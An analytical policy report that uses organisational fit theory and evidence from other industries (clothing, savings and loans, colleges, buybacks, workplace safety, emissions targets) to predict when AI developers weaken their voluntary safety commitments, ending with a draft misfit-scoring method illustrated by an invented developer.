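Nicolaj Siggelkow traced this problem at the American clothing company Liz Claiborne in *Change in the Presence of Fit* (2001). In the 1980s the company sold coordinated outfits for working women through department stores, which ordered well ahead and could not reorder during the season. The company therefore knew how much to make before production started, which suited its reliance on distant factories and delivery times of several months.

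By the early 1990s many department stores were short of money, so they wanted to buy less in advance and reorder whatever sold. Liz Claiborne began to accept reorders but kept its slow production system, so it had to make clothes and pay to store them before it knew which ones the stores would want. Accepting reorders was a sensible response to the stores, but without other changes it made the company's choices less consistent with each other. The company's performance recovered after a new chief executive, Paul Charron, changed several parts of the system together.

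The recovery did not last. CNNMoney (2008) reported that the company's shares returned 430% under Charron, but a decade later his strategy was "out of gas". Acquisitions had become more expensive, and its brands weren't getting the operational and marketing support they needed. Annual sales of the flagship brand had fallen from more than $1 billion to an estimated $750 million. This looks like the later version of Donaldson's cycle, in which a successful company grows until its structure and resources no longer suit it.

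Klaas points out in *Structural Adaptation to Regain fit* that Donaldson's cycle handles one misfit at a time, so an organisation with several misfits can use it only if managers can fix each one independently. Liz Claiborne's managers could not fix theirs independently.

An AI developer's release schedule is probably connected to many other choices. Investors have valued the company on expected growth, customers expect new models, and the developer may have paid for computing power that it needs to use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 study that assesses voluntary commitments, argues that competition adds to the pressure because rivals can undercut a developer that spends money on safety.

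*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, identifies investors, suppliers and employees who hold large stakes in future profits as people who would resist a slower strategy. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on these groups, although both companies limited the power of ordinary shareholders. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, Microsoft and the staff got him reinstated. A board that tried to slow releases might meet the same opposition.

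By contrast, a testing commitment may connect to little besides the testing team. If so, managers can drop it without redesigning anything else, and k is low while s is high. A developer can change that by making other parts of its business depend on the commitment. If customers' contracts require the tests and specialists joined the company because of them, removing the commitment would create new misfits.

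### Slack and delay

*Organizational Portfolio Theory* (Donaldson, 2000) starts from the finding that organisations tend to put off necessary changes until poor performance becomes a crisis. Misfit is only one influence on performance, so rising demand or a large investment can hide its effects. If only a crisis forces change, a rich developer could remain in misfit for years.

The cheapest-repair rule does not account for slack. On a strict calculation, Cedar gains by paying $12 million to avoid an expected loss of $38 million, however much money it has. But managers with plenty of money may never make the calculation, so the rule is most likely to hold when performance falls below target or the expected loss is too large to ignore.

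*How Resources Affect Strategic Change and Performance in Turbulent Environments* (Kraatz and Zajac, 2001) found that organisations with more of the resources their industry had historically valued were much less likely to change strategy. Their reluctance did little harm to their performance and may have helped it. Tolerating a misfit can therefore be reasonable, especially if the pressure to change may be temporary.

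Slack may also affect which repair a developer chooses. In the study by Kuusela and colleagues, slack made companies below target more inclined to buy businesses and less inclined to sell them. By the same reasoning, a rich developer should be more willing than a poor one to fund a commitment.

But money is only one kind of slack. A developer with billions in the bank may have no spare computing power, and money cannot add three weeks to a schedule when a rival is about to release a model. Managers also judge performance against that of their peers, as Kuusela and colleagues assumed when setting the performance targets in their study. Managers at a developer with record revenue may still feel that they are failing if a competitor is growing faster.

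A defender of the theory could also use slack to explain away any developer that keeps its commitments despite a large misfit. An analyst should therefore score each developer's spare money, computing power and time separately, before checking whether it kept its commitments.

### Three predictions

Donaldson's cycle and the cheapest-repair rule together lead to three predictions about safety frameworks.

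The prediction is that developers with the largest misfit will weaken their commitments most. A larger misfit means a larger L, so more repairs are worth making. This assumes that dropping a commitment is usually cheaper than funding it, and that developers have similar amounts of slack. The prediction fails if developers with small misfits weaken as large a share of their commitments as the rest.

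**Developers drop costly, specific commitments first.** An expensive commitment costs more to fund and causes a greater loss if the developer is unprepared. Specific wording makes it harder to keep a commitment on paper without following it. If Cedar promised testing by ten people for four weeks, it cannot pass off two people and one week as meeting that promise, but it could if it had promised only "appropriate testing". We should therefore expect developers to revise specific commitments openly and quietly fall short of vague ones. Specific wording also raises k by making a removal easier to notice, so this prediction depends on exposure being the greater worry.

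Anthropic's removal of a commitment to delete model weights fits this pattern. Zhu found that the company's announcement described a move to "more realistic unilateral commitments" but did not mention the deletion commitment. However, the removal was already public when this prediction was written, so it only illustrates the prediction.

**Developers drop a commitment shortly before it would bind.** An if-then commitment costs little while the threshold is far away. For Cedar, L is $95 million multiplied by the chance of reaching the threshold, and it passes the $12 million cost of dropping the commitment when that chance reaches about 13%. At 5%, Cedar would leave the commitment unchanged, but one round of tests could raise the estimate to 40% and put Cedar under sudden pressure to revise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that in 2025 several developers announced that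 new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out a model having crossed a threshold. Revisions should cluster between such news and the date the safeguards fall due.

The rule also differs from Donaldson's original cycle in timing. In the cycle, an organisation changes after its performance falls, so the cycle predicts that a developer will drop a commitment after it has delayed a release or lost the developer money. Under the rule, managers can act on a loss they expect. If developers mostly weaken commitments after the delay or loss, that would favour Donaldson's version.

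The predictions about costly commitments and timing could both come true even if fit theory were wrong, because any company that dislikes expense might drop its most expensive promises just before they fall due. The prediction about which developers weaken their commitments most is the real test of misfit, but it is also the hardest to check because so few frameworks have been published. Studies of strategic change in other industries have far more organisations to compare.

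## Whether misfit predicted change in other industries

Studies of other industries provide evidence on whether misfit lowers performance and whether organisations with a misfit go on to change, which are two links in Donaldson's cycle. None of these studies followed a safety commitment. The nearest equivalent is the mission of American liberal arts colleges, many of which departed from it in response to market conditions after 1970.

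### Savings and loan institutions

American savings and loan institutions took deposits from households and lent most of the money as mortgages. This worked while interest rates were stable. When rates rose sharply around 1980, an institution might earn 6% on thirty-year loans from the 1960s while paying 10% to keep its depositors. At about the same time, the federal government let these institutions enter new markets, including consumer and business lending. Thousands of similar organisations therefore had to decide whether to change strategy.

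*Modeling the dynamics of strategic fit* (Zajac, Kraatz and Bresser, 2000) used data over time on more than 4,000 savings and loan institutions. It derived from each institution's environment and resources when the institution should change its strategy, in which direction and by how much. The prescribed timing, direction and size of the change all helped to predict what the institutions did. Institutions that changed either less or more than the model prescribed performed worse.

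Suppose the model prescribed moving 10% of an institution's lending from mortgages to business loans. An institution that moved nothing would remain exposed to changes in interest rates, while one that moved 30% would be lending to many businesses its staff had no experience judging. A fit score for AI developers should likewise be able to identify a developer that has no good reason to revise its safety framework, as well as one under pressure to do so.

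Erratic change may not have caused the poorer performance, since a badly managed institution might both change erratically and lose money. Also, an institution that moved into business loans was not breaking a public promise, unlike an AI developer that abandons a public safety commitment.

*Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Haveman, 1992) found that change could improve the performance and survival of California savings and loan associations if it responded to a dramatic shift in the environment and built on what they already did well. The second condition matters for how an AI developer repairs a misfit, because one that already runs good safety tests can probably expand them more easily than another can start from nothing. But the evidence comes from one industry in one state during an unusual upheaval.

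### What misfit costs

Donaldson's cycle and the cheapest-repair rule both assume that misfit is costly.

Burton, Lauridsen and Obel's *Return on Assets Loss from Situational and Contingency Misfits* (2002) tested whether misfits lowered return on assets in 224 small and medium-sized Danish firms. It defined misfits with if-then rules. For example, a rule might identify a misfit if a firm depends on new products and its top managers make every decision. Situational misfits were clashes among a firm's circumstances, such as a strategy of constant innovation in a market that wants the same product every year. Contingency misfits were clashes between a firm's circumstances and its structure. Firms with either type earned a lower return on assets than firms with none.

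Burton and colleagues also expected firms with several misfits to do worse than firms with one, but found no such pattern. This casts some doubt on profile deviation, the distance formula that this analysis favours for scoring developers. With equal weights, three equal departures from the ideal give a distance about 1.7 times as large as one does. If a single misfit causes most of the loss, recording only whether a developer has any misfit might predict as well as the distance does. The finding also gives less reason to expect that developers with the largest misfit will weaken their commitments most, because that prediction assumes that a larger misfit causes a larger loss. However, 224 firms may be too few to reveal a real effect, and the finding concerns the number of misfits, not their size.

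If the finding is right, misfits are also harder to repair. A developer that hired enough testers but kept an impossible release schedule might see no improvement, and its managers could conclude that the testers were a waste of money. But the study compares different firms, so it cannot show what happens when one firm repairs its misfits one at a time.

Other researchers have had trouble finding any loss of performance from misfit. *A Comparative Analysis of the Influence that Different Fit Perspectives Have On Firm Performance* (Pertusa‐Ortega, Molina‐Azorín and Claver‐Cortés, 2008) compared several definitions of fit to see whether the choice of definition explained why earlier results conflicted. It largely failed to confirm the expected link between fit and performance. Drazin and Van de Ven had found only a weak link in their study of employment offices. Misfit probably does reduce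 performance on average, but an analyst cannot assume that a particular misfit is harmful enough to force a change.

Part of the difficulty may be that organisations must satisfy outsiders as well as work efficiently. *Contingency Fit, Institutional Fit, and Firm Performance*, which drew on 3,259 respondents in 1,904 companies, measured the demands of a company's task environment and the institutional demands on its design. Fit with each helped explain performance, and the two kinds of fit depended on each other. A safety framework might fit a developer's release schedule poorly but fit the expectations of governments and customers well. A score that covered only strategy, structure and resources would miss that reason for keeping the framework.

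To predict change, misfit also has to last long enough to be measured before the organisation changes. Lin and colleagues followed Taiwanese electronics companies from 2004 to 2011 and found that internal fit had momentum, which is somewhat encouraging. If fit carries over from year to year, a score based on last year's documents should still be informative.

### Colleges that left the liberal arts

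A traditional liberal arts college teaches subjects such as history, physics and philosophy to undergraduates on a small residential campus, and does not train them for particular jobs. From the 1970s, this mission suited the market less and less. Students increasingly wanted professional degrees, and cheap public universities were expanding. The number of Americans aged 18 and 19 also fell, from 8.7 million in 1979 to 6.9 million in 1992.

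*Exploring the limits of the new institutionalism* (Kraatz and Zajac, 1996) followed 631 private liberal arts colleges from 1971 to 1986. The new institutionalism holds that organisations conform to what their field considers legitimate, even when this is inefficient, because outsiders withdraw support from those that don't. It implied that the colleges would stick to the liberal arts, or at least copy the most prestigious colleges. Instead, many added professional and vocational programmes. Changes in students' preferences and differences in local economies and populations strongly predicted which colleges did so.

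Contrary to expectation, the new programmes also did no harm to the colleges' enrolment or survival, and often helped. In the cheapest-repair rule, this means that k, the cost of dropping the commitment, turned out to be low. Zajac and Kraatz also worked on the savings and loan study, so the two results are not fully independent support for the theory.

Jaquette (2013), in *Why Do Colleges Become Universities?*, doubted that the colleges had broken much of a taboo. By 1966, 87% of them awarded at least one professional bachelor's degree, and at the median college such degrees were 37% of the total. Perhaps few people objected because the practice was already familiar. Even so, Jaquette's figures show the median share rising from 35% in 1970 to 64% in 1985, a large change during the period that Kraatz and Zajac studied.

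The finding on survival also looks less certain over a longer period. Jaquette counted 124 closures and mergers among 678 colleges by 2010, many more than earlier researchers had reported. Only eight of the 124 had first become universities. So about 5% of the 175 colleges that became universities between 1966 and 2010 later closed or merged, compared with 23% of the rest. But this comparison is biased in favour of the colleges that changed, because a college that closed in 1975, for example, could not have become a university in 1985.

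Most of the liberal arts colleges that lost their traditional form stayed open. In 1990 the economist David Breneman found that only 212 of about 600 liberal arts colleges still awarded at least 40% of their degrees in the liberal arts and had no significant graduate programmes. A later study found that 130 of the 212 remained in their traditional form, according to Michigan State University (2025), where one of the study's authors worked. Times Higher Education's *Disappearing Liberal Arts Colleges* reported that only a handful of the 212 had closed or merged, while 36 had changed their missions "dramatically".

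Many colleges continued to call themselves liberal arts colleges. Using data from 1993, Michael Delucchi found that 70% of the institutions studied claimed a liberal arts curriculum while awarding at least 60% of their degrees in professional fields. This decoupling was easy because nobody had set a limit on how many business degrees a liberal arts college could award. It fits the earlier prediction that organisations will quietly fall short of vague commitments.

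### When a college changed its name

Jaquette argued that a college that replaces "college" with "university" in its name is publicly giving up its old mission. The study therefore comes closer than the others to examining a formal revision of a commitment. It covered 1972 to 2010 and compared each year's name changes with the colleges' circumstances two years earlier. A test of misfit needs this order, with the circumstances measured before the change.

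The table shows some of the study's coefficients as changes in the odds that a college would become a university in a given year. The final column comes from versions of the model that also account for which degrees the college already offered.

| Difference between two otherwise similar colleges | Change in odds | Change in odds, allowing for degrees offered |
|---|---|---|
| First-year enrolment is half as large | +32% | +12%, not statistically significant |
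| Other undergraduate enrolment is twice as large | +193% | +115% |
| The college is 50 years older | −45% | −42% |
| Universities make up 10 percentage points more of the similar colleges within 100 miles | +13% | +22% |
| Professional degrees make up 10 percentage points more of its bachelor's degrees | Not included | +33% |
| It has added one more field of professional master's degrees | Not included | +50% |

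Colleges that were losing first-year students, their traditional customers, were more likely to change their names. This effect shrank once the model included the degrees each college offered, which suggests that falling enrolment led to name changes mainly by changing what colleges taught. Colleges typically added professional bachelor's degrees, awarded more of them, added professional master's degrees and only then changed their names.

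If AI developers behave the same way, smaller testing teams and hurried evaluations will be early signs of erosion, and a revised safety framework will be a late one. Jaquette also cites research on German companies, which were more likely to adopt a controversial form of executive pay if they had already adopted other practices considered illegitimate. Past departures from a commitment may therefore predict the next one, even if nobody measures misfit.

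Colleges with larger numbers of other undergraduates were much more likely to become universities, which complicates the idea that organisations change when they are failing. Many of these colleges had probably found new groups of students, such as transfer students, before the change, and then renamed themselves to match what they were already doing. The new name would have restored fit, but while performance was recovering.

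Conditions outside the college were poor predictors of a name change. The number of teenagers in the state made no clear difference, and colleges near large public universities were less likely to change, although Jaquette had expected the opposite. Kraatz and Zajac, by contrast, found that local conditions had strong effects, possibly because the two studies measured different outcomes. Market conditions may push a college to change its courses, while the decision to announce a new mission may depend more on how far the courses have already changed.

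Money was also a poor predictor of change. In the main analysis, colleges with more income from sources other than tuition were no less likely to change their names. In an earlier study covering 1990 to 1998, Christopher Morphew found no evidence that poorer colleges were more likely to become universities. Financial slack may therefore protect a commitment less than the previous section suggested.

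Demand for the original product seems to have protected it better. Of the 41 most selective colleges, which had plenty of applicants who wanted a traditional education, only one became a university. The rate was 39% among colleges near the bottom of the selectivity scale, but only 20% at the very bottom, where 57% had closed by 2010. The colleges under the greatest pressure often closed before they could change. In Donaldson's cycle, they count as organisations that failed to regain fit, but a count of survivors alone would leave them out. A study of AI developers could likewise miss one that was in serious trouble and sold itself to a rival before revising its framework.

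Colleges also copied one another. Many belonged to consortia, groups that met to cooperate and discuss strategy. The odds that a college would become a university rose by almost 90% for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of its consortium's members that had already done so. Members were also more likely to follow if the earlier changes had increased enrolment. A college could copy its peers without having a misfit itself, so a test of fit theory has to allow for imitation. Jaquette made no strong causal claims, partly because the study had no measures of budget deficits, college presidents or governing boards.

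### Whether the colleges broke their promise

Liberal arts colleges that added professional degrees may have given up one part of their commitment to keep the rest. *Abandoning the Liberal Arts?* (Miller, Kilgo and colleagues, 2014) considers the possibility that nursing or business students paid for the small classes and residential campus that a college could no longer afford otherwise.

They tested this with data from 28 liberal arts colleges. Students took the same tests and questionnaires when they arrived, at the end of their first year and in their fourth year. These covered critical thinking, moral reasoning, leadership and other abilities that a liberal arts education is supposed to develop. On most measures, whether students took a professional or a liberal arts major did not significantly predict how much they gained.

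This is decent evidence that a nursing student at a small college can still get much of what the college promises. It is weaker evidence that the colleges preserved their mission, because the study compared students at the same kind of college. If adding professional programmes had made teaching worse for everybody, the study could still have found no difference between the groups. A better test would compare colleges that added the programmes with similar colleges that did not.

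An AI developer could defend a revision in the same way, by arguing that it has to release models quickly to pay for its safety research, so relaxing a testing rule protects the larger purpose. The college evidence shows that such an argument is not always an excuse. It also shows that the developer would have to measure whether its models are as safe as they would have been under the old rule, not just point out that it still has a safety team.

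### From explanation to forecast

All these studies explained changes that had already happened, which is easier than forecasting because a model can fit chance patterns in the data used to build it. A stricter test would be to build the model on one group of organisations, or one period, and check its predictions on another. With Jaquette's 39 years of data, a researcher could estimate the effects from name changes before 1990, rank the remaining colleges by how likely they were to change their names, and compare that ranking with the changes that followed.

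Even a sound model would be poor at predicting when a college will change. In any one year, only about 1% of the colleges in Jaquette's sample became universities. Halving a college's first-year enrolment would raise its chance to about 1.3%, so an analyst who picked out 100 such colleges should expect one or two of them to change their names in a year. More than a quarter of the colleges changed over the whole period, so it is much easier to predict which colleges will eventually change than when.

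AI developers revise their frameworks far more often than colleges change their names, so an analyst would not have to wait decades for results. But with only about a dozen developers, there is too little data to estimate a new model. The analyst cannot reuse the college coefficients either, because first-year enrolment has no known equivalent for a developer, and can borrow only the direction of each effect. A developer should be more likely to loosen a commitment if its main customers are leaving, its practice already departs from the written commitment, or its peers have loosened theirs.

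A larger gap in the evidence is that none of these studies tested whether organisations kept specific promises. The savings and loan institutions had not promised anyone that they would stick to mortgages, and the Danish study measured profits. The colleges had a public mission, but it set no threshold or deadline, and outsiders could not easily tell when a college had broken it. Safety commitments are often more specific, which could make them harder to drop quietly. Corporate pledges with published targets and dates are a closer comparison.

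## Which corporate promises were kept, and what predicted it

Companies often make promises specific enough for outsiders to check, such as buying back a stated number of shares or cutting emissions by a certain year. Researchers have followed several kinds of promise to see which companies kept them. Almost none of these studies were designed to test fit theory, but most measured some aspect of a company's strategy, structure or resourcing.

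### Why organisations adopt policies they do not follow

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave the classic explanation of decoupling. Outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have certain policies and departments, whether or not these help it do its work. Having them brings legitimacy, which helps the organisation raise money and survive. But following the policies to the letter may get in the way of the work, so the organisation can adopt them, let its staff carry on as before, and trust that staff are complying without checking.

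*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) mentions a small college whose affirmative action officer issued formal policies that met the legal requirements but kept discretion over whom the college hired and promoted.

In fit theory, such an organisation has to suit two environments with different requirements. Decoupling lets its policy suit one and its practice suit the other. The organisation is then no longer under pressure to remove a misfit, so a decoupled commitment can stay published for years.

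### Buyback plans and powerful chief executives

Meyer and Rowan explained why organisations decouple, but not which ones will. Westphal and Zajac studied share buybacks to find out. In a buyback plan, a company says it will buy a stated number of its own shares, which investors usually welcome because it returns cash that managers might otherwise waste. The board approves the plan, but no date is set for the purchases, so a company can announce a plan and buy few shares or none.

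Westphal and Zajac studied 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991, when such plans became fashionable. In an average year, a company with a plan bought 9% of the shares available under it. They also scored each chief executive's power over the board, using four facts:

- how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors
- how many of the directors had joined since the chief executive took office
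- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how much of the company's stock the directors owned

Companies with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their buyback plans. Westphal and Zajac argue that buybacks use up cash that executives would rather control, so carrying out a plan depends on a board that will insist on it. The effect was small. An increase in power of about one standard deviation lowered annual purchases by 0.4 percentage points, from 9% to 8.6%.

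Companies also learned from others with which they shared directors. If those others had bought none of the shares they announced, a company would buy about 2 percentage points less each year than if they had bought them all. The gap grew to 3.4 points if the chief executive was one unit more powerful than average, and shrank to 1.0 if one unit less powerful. This moderation effect suggests that a board's independence matters most when executives have already seen others get away with an empty promise.

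Companies with more cash flow per share bought back slightly less of the stock they had promised to buy, and the effect was about as large as that of the chief executive's power. A developer that can easily afford its safety commitments may likewise have leaders who would rather spend the money on something else.

*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found decoupling in plans that companies adopted to tie the chief executive's pay to shareholders' interests. In 54% of cases the company never awarded any shares under the plan. This was especially common at companies with powerful chief executives and at those that had performed poorly. Early adopters were more likely to intend to use the plans than later ones, which were more likely to want the appearance of reform. By analogy, AI developers that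 published safety frameworks only after the Seoul summit had made them an industry norm may be less likely to follow them than developers that published earlier.

*Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) used ten years of data on more than 400 corporations and found that a company's share price could rise significantly when it adopted an incentive plan, even if it never carried the plan out. Adopting a plan for show also made more substantial reforms less likely. If governments respond to safety frameworks as investors did to these plans, a framework that a developer ignores could be worse than none, because it would reduce the pressure on the developer.

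### Short of money, or short of time

The best evidence on resourcing comes from injuries and accidents, which show whether companies let safety worsen when money is tight. This evidence does not involve specific promises.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, or 22 percentage points of its assets, its workplaces had about 5.6% more injuries the following year. The analysis compared each workplace with itself over time, so the result was not simply due to dangerous industries borrowing more. Injuries also had no relationship with a firm's later debt, so it is less likely that they caused the borrowing.

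The results for cash were less clear. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but this relationship vanished when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore studied three events that changed firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. A tax holiday in 2004 gave a windfall to firms with untaxed foreign profits. The financial crisis reduced the cash available to firms with large debts due in 2008. Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil producers could spend on their other businesses. The estimates imply that an increase of one standard deviation in cash flow reduces injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. The oil test included only 19 oil producers, but something else is unlikely to have produced similar results in all three tests.

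Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and serious accidents are rare, so managers struggle to show what it achieved. Tests for catastrophic abilities in AI models have the same problem. If a developer halves its testing budget and nothing goes wrong that year, the cut will seem to have saved money without doing any harm.

An earlier study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found instead that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small, and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that hurt workers without breaking a rule. A developer short of money might similarly run every test its framework requires, but give less time to each.

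Airlines also tend to be safer when they are more profitable. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year, or about 3.2 per million departures instead of 3.4. The relationship was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so good managers who achieve both profits and safety probably do not fully explain it. It was strongest among the smaller airlines, with no clear effect among the largest. Rose suggests this may be because large airlines can raise money more easily or because regulators watch them more closely.

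However, a later study by Peter Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. They were least safe when they were close to their profit target, perhaps because a small saving on safety could be enough to reach it. A score that assumes more money always means more safety would miss this pattern.

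*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separated the effect of having money from the effect of being busy. When world metal prices rose, American metal mines had more injuries and broke more safety rules. The mines had more money, but the output they lost by spending time on safety was also worth more. Events that only gave the mines more cash reduced injuries.

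An AI developer in a boom is in much the same position as a mine when prices are high. It may have plenty of money, but each week of testing costs more in lost sales. After the refund promise, funding the tests would cost Cedar, the invented developer, $18 million, while keeping only the words would cost $20 million. Suppose that demand then doubles the cost of each week's delay to $10 million. The expected cost of the three extra weeks rises to 0.4 × 3 × $10 million = $12 million. Adding the $12 million for staff brings the cost of funding the commitment to $24 million. If the other costs stay the same, Cedar will keep only the words, even though it is richer.

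Revenue is a poor measure of a developer's resources. If higher revenue comes from higher demand, the developer may also be more tempted to skip tests.

### Self-regulation with and without inspection

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is closer to a safety framework than buybacks are. The industry's trade association launched it in 1989, after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and public opinion turned against the whole industry. All members had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association did not require outside checks and had expelled nobody for failing to comply.

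In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used records of toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. Members tended to be large, well known and heavily dependent on chemicals, and they polluted more than similar companies in their sectors. The companies that joined were often those with the most to gain from a better reputation, and joining could improve it whether or not they reduced their emissions.

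There is no sign that the programme helped its members cut emissions, as they did not improve any faster than non-members. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. The evidence is too weak to conclude that the programme slowed its members down. One analysis found that members improved significantly more slowly relative to their sectors, but the difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start.

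King and Lenox contrast this with American nuclear power, where the industry's own safety body was reputed to be effective. It had far fewer companies to oversee, and they competed less with one another. It could also turn to a government regulator, and had twice passed on its assessment of an operator. In one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. We cannot tell from the comparison which of these differences mattered most. AI developers compete about as strongly as the chemical companies, but there are only a few of them, as with the nuclear operators.

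The chemical industry later moved towards outside checks. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted an industry representative as saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King wrote that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and also need impartial evaluation.

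*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when American industrial facilities followed through on commitments to police their own compliance with environmental law. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. A threat may produce promises from companies that don't intend to change, and surveillance makes a promise harder to ignore afterwards.

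Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement, since it works least well on the organisations that most need to improve.

The effect of monitoring also depends on what the monitor wants. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain more control over how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that the resulting pressure to cut costs made workplaces more dangerous. An investor who closely monitors an AI developer may therefore weaken its safety commitments, especially if the investor mainly cares about the developer's spending.

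### Emissions targets that disappeared

Corporate emissions targets are public and usually voluntary, with a number and a date. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. Of these, 88 companies (about 9%) are known to have missed their targets, and the targets of another 320 (31%) disappeared.

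The Finnish airline Finnair was among the companies whose targets disappeared. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), its financial statements did not mention the target when 2020 arrived. Finnair had set new targets of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045. An AI developer could similarly replace a commitment that is about to take effect with a more ambitious one that will not take effect for years.

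Companies that missed their targets faced almost no consequences. The media covered only three of the 88, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction from the stock market and no significant change in the companies' environmental ratings. Yet those ratings, and the tone of media coverage, had improved significantly when the companies first announced the targets. In the cheapest-repair rule, this means that k, what a company loses by dropping a commitment, was close to zero for many companies. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of the research on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that journalists were more likely to report an outcome if the company had disclosed it. A company that expected to miss its target therefore had a reason to stay silent.

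Even so, 61% of the companies had targets that neither failed nor disappeared. Most companies may keep their promises even when nobody is watching, or the targets may have been easy. The climate researcher Richard Heede told Columbia News Service that such commitments were "often modest". To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how much each company had to change to meet its target, which is close to the size of its misfit.

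*Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, identified 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall in response. Prices fell further when the company's disclosures were more credible, and the companies whose prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more. Investors apparently recognised which companies would spend money on keeping their promises.

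Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why companies would keep such a promise despite the fall in their share price. Some of the benefits arrive later, when climate regulation takes effect, and some executives' pay depends on environmental goals. Expected regulation can align a costly promise with a company's strategy, and executive pay can align it with the company's structure. Both could apply to an AI developer. If it expects the law to require outside testing soon, it gains less by dropping a promise to do it now.

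### Whether the combination predicts better

None of these studies scored a company's strategy, structure and resourcing together and then checked whether the company kept a promise, so they cannot show that fit as a whole predicts better than its parts. But they give some idea of how well the alternatives predict.

Resources alone look like a poor predictor, because their effect changes direction from case to case. Extra cash made workplaces safer but was associated with less follow-through on buybacks, and high metal prices made mines both richer and more dangerous. How a company uses money seems to depend on who controls the money and what else they could do with it. Fit theory would predict this, but so would ordinary economics.

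Monitoring is a stronger competing explanation. Someone who knew only whether a capable outsider was checking a promise could have guessed that nuclear operators would do better than chemical companies. But monitoring cannot explain why companies under similar scrutiny behave differently. Hardly anyone was checking the 2020 emissions targets, yet some companies dropped theirs and others did not. If misfit is useful, it should help explain these differences.

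The best support for combining factors comes from the buyback and mining studies. In the buyback study, other companies' empty promises had over three times as much effect under a powerful chief executive as under a weak one. In the mines, money improved safety only when it did not come with higher demand. These results make it plausible that strategy, structure and resourcing work together. However, each result involves only two factors, and those in the buyback study were executives' power and what they had learned from other companies, neither of which measures strategy or resourcing.

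The effects are also too small to judge any one company with confidence, even though a difference of 0.4 percentage points in annual share purchases is detectable across hundreds of companies. King and Lenox's simpler models explained less than 7% of the variation in how quickly companies reduced their emissions. An effect of that size would be almost impossible to detect among about a dozen AI developers.

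A misfit score for AI developers should therefore have to predict better than a simple forecast based on whether an outsider checks the commitment and whether the developer has broken a similar one before. The developer's record belongs in the forecast because past behaviour was informative in two of the studies. Facilities with poor records were less likely to police themselves, and companies that had left their incentive plans unused completed less of their buybacks.

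Suppose developers have 60 commitments between them and 15 later erode. The simple forecast picks the 15 that look most at risk, and 8 of them do erode. If adding misfit scores raises the number correct to 11, the scores probably capture something about strategy, structure or resourcing that the two questions missed. If the number stays at 8, the simple forecast is better because it needs far less information about what happens inside each company.

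## How misfit in an AI developer could be scored

Comparing misfit with a simpler forecast requires a way to score it. The method below is new to this report and untested. It scores one commitment at one developer on one date, using facts that an outsider can find and only documents that existed by that date. A single score for the whole developer would be too coarse, because a company may find it easy to publish a report every six months and very hard to delay a release.

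Misfit is scored on twelve items. Each scores 0 if the developer's situation suits the commitment, 1 if there is some strain and 2 if there is a clear conflict. The ideal is 0 on every item, and a surplus of staff or time also scores 0.

Scorers should support each score with their reasoning and quotations from their sources, as Stelling and colleagues did when they assessed twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Readers can then see exactly where they disagree. If the evidence for an item is missing, the scorer should calculate the result twice, once scoring the item 0 and once scoring it 2, and publish both results.

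The example is Cedar, the invented developer that promised four weeks of testing by ten specialists but has only two specialists and one week.

### Strategy

| What scores 2 | Public source | How the source can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **New models:** most revenue comes from models that the commitment could delay | Prospectus, annual accounts | Accounts may divide revenue by type of customer, not by model |
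| **Need for money:** the developer must raise capital or grow fast to pay its bills | Prospectus, reports of funding rounds | A headline total may cover many years of payments |
| **Rivals:** a delay would let a competitor take customers | Benchmark results, customer surveys | Rivals' unreleased models do not appear |
| **Safety appeal:** few customers or employees chose the developer for its safety record | Customers' statements, staff letters | People may give the reason that sounds best |

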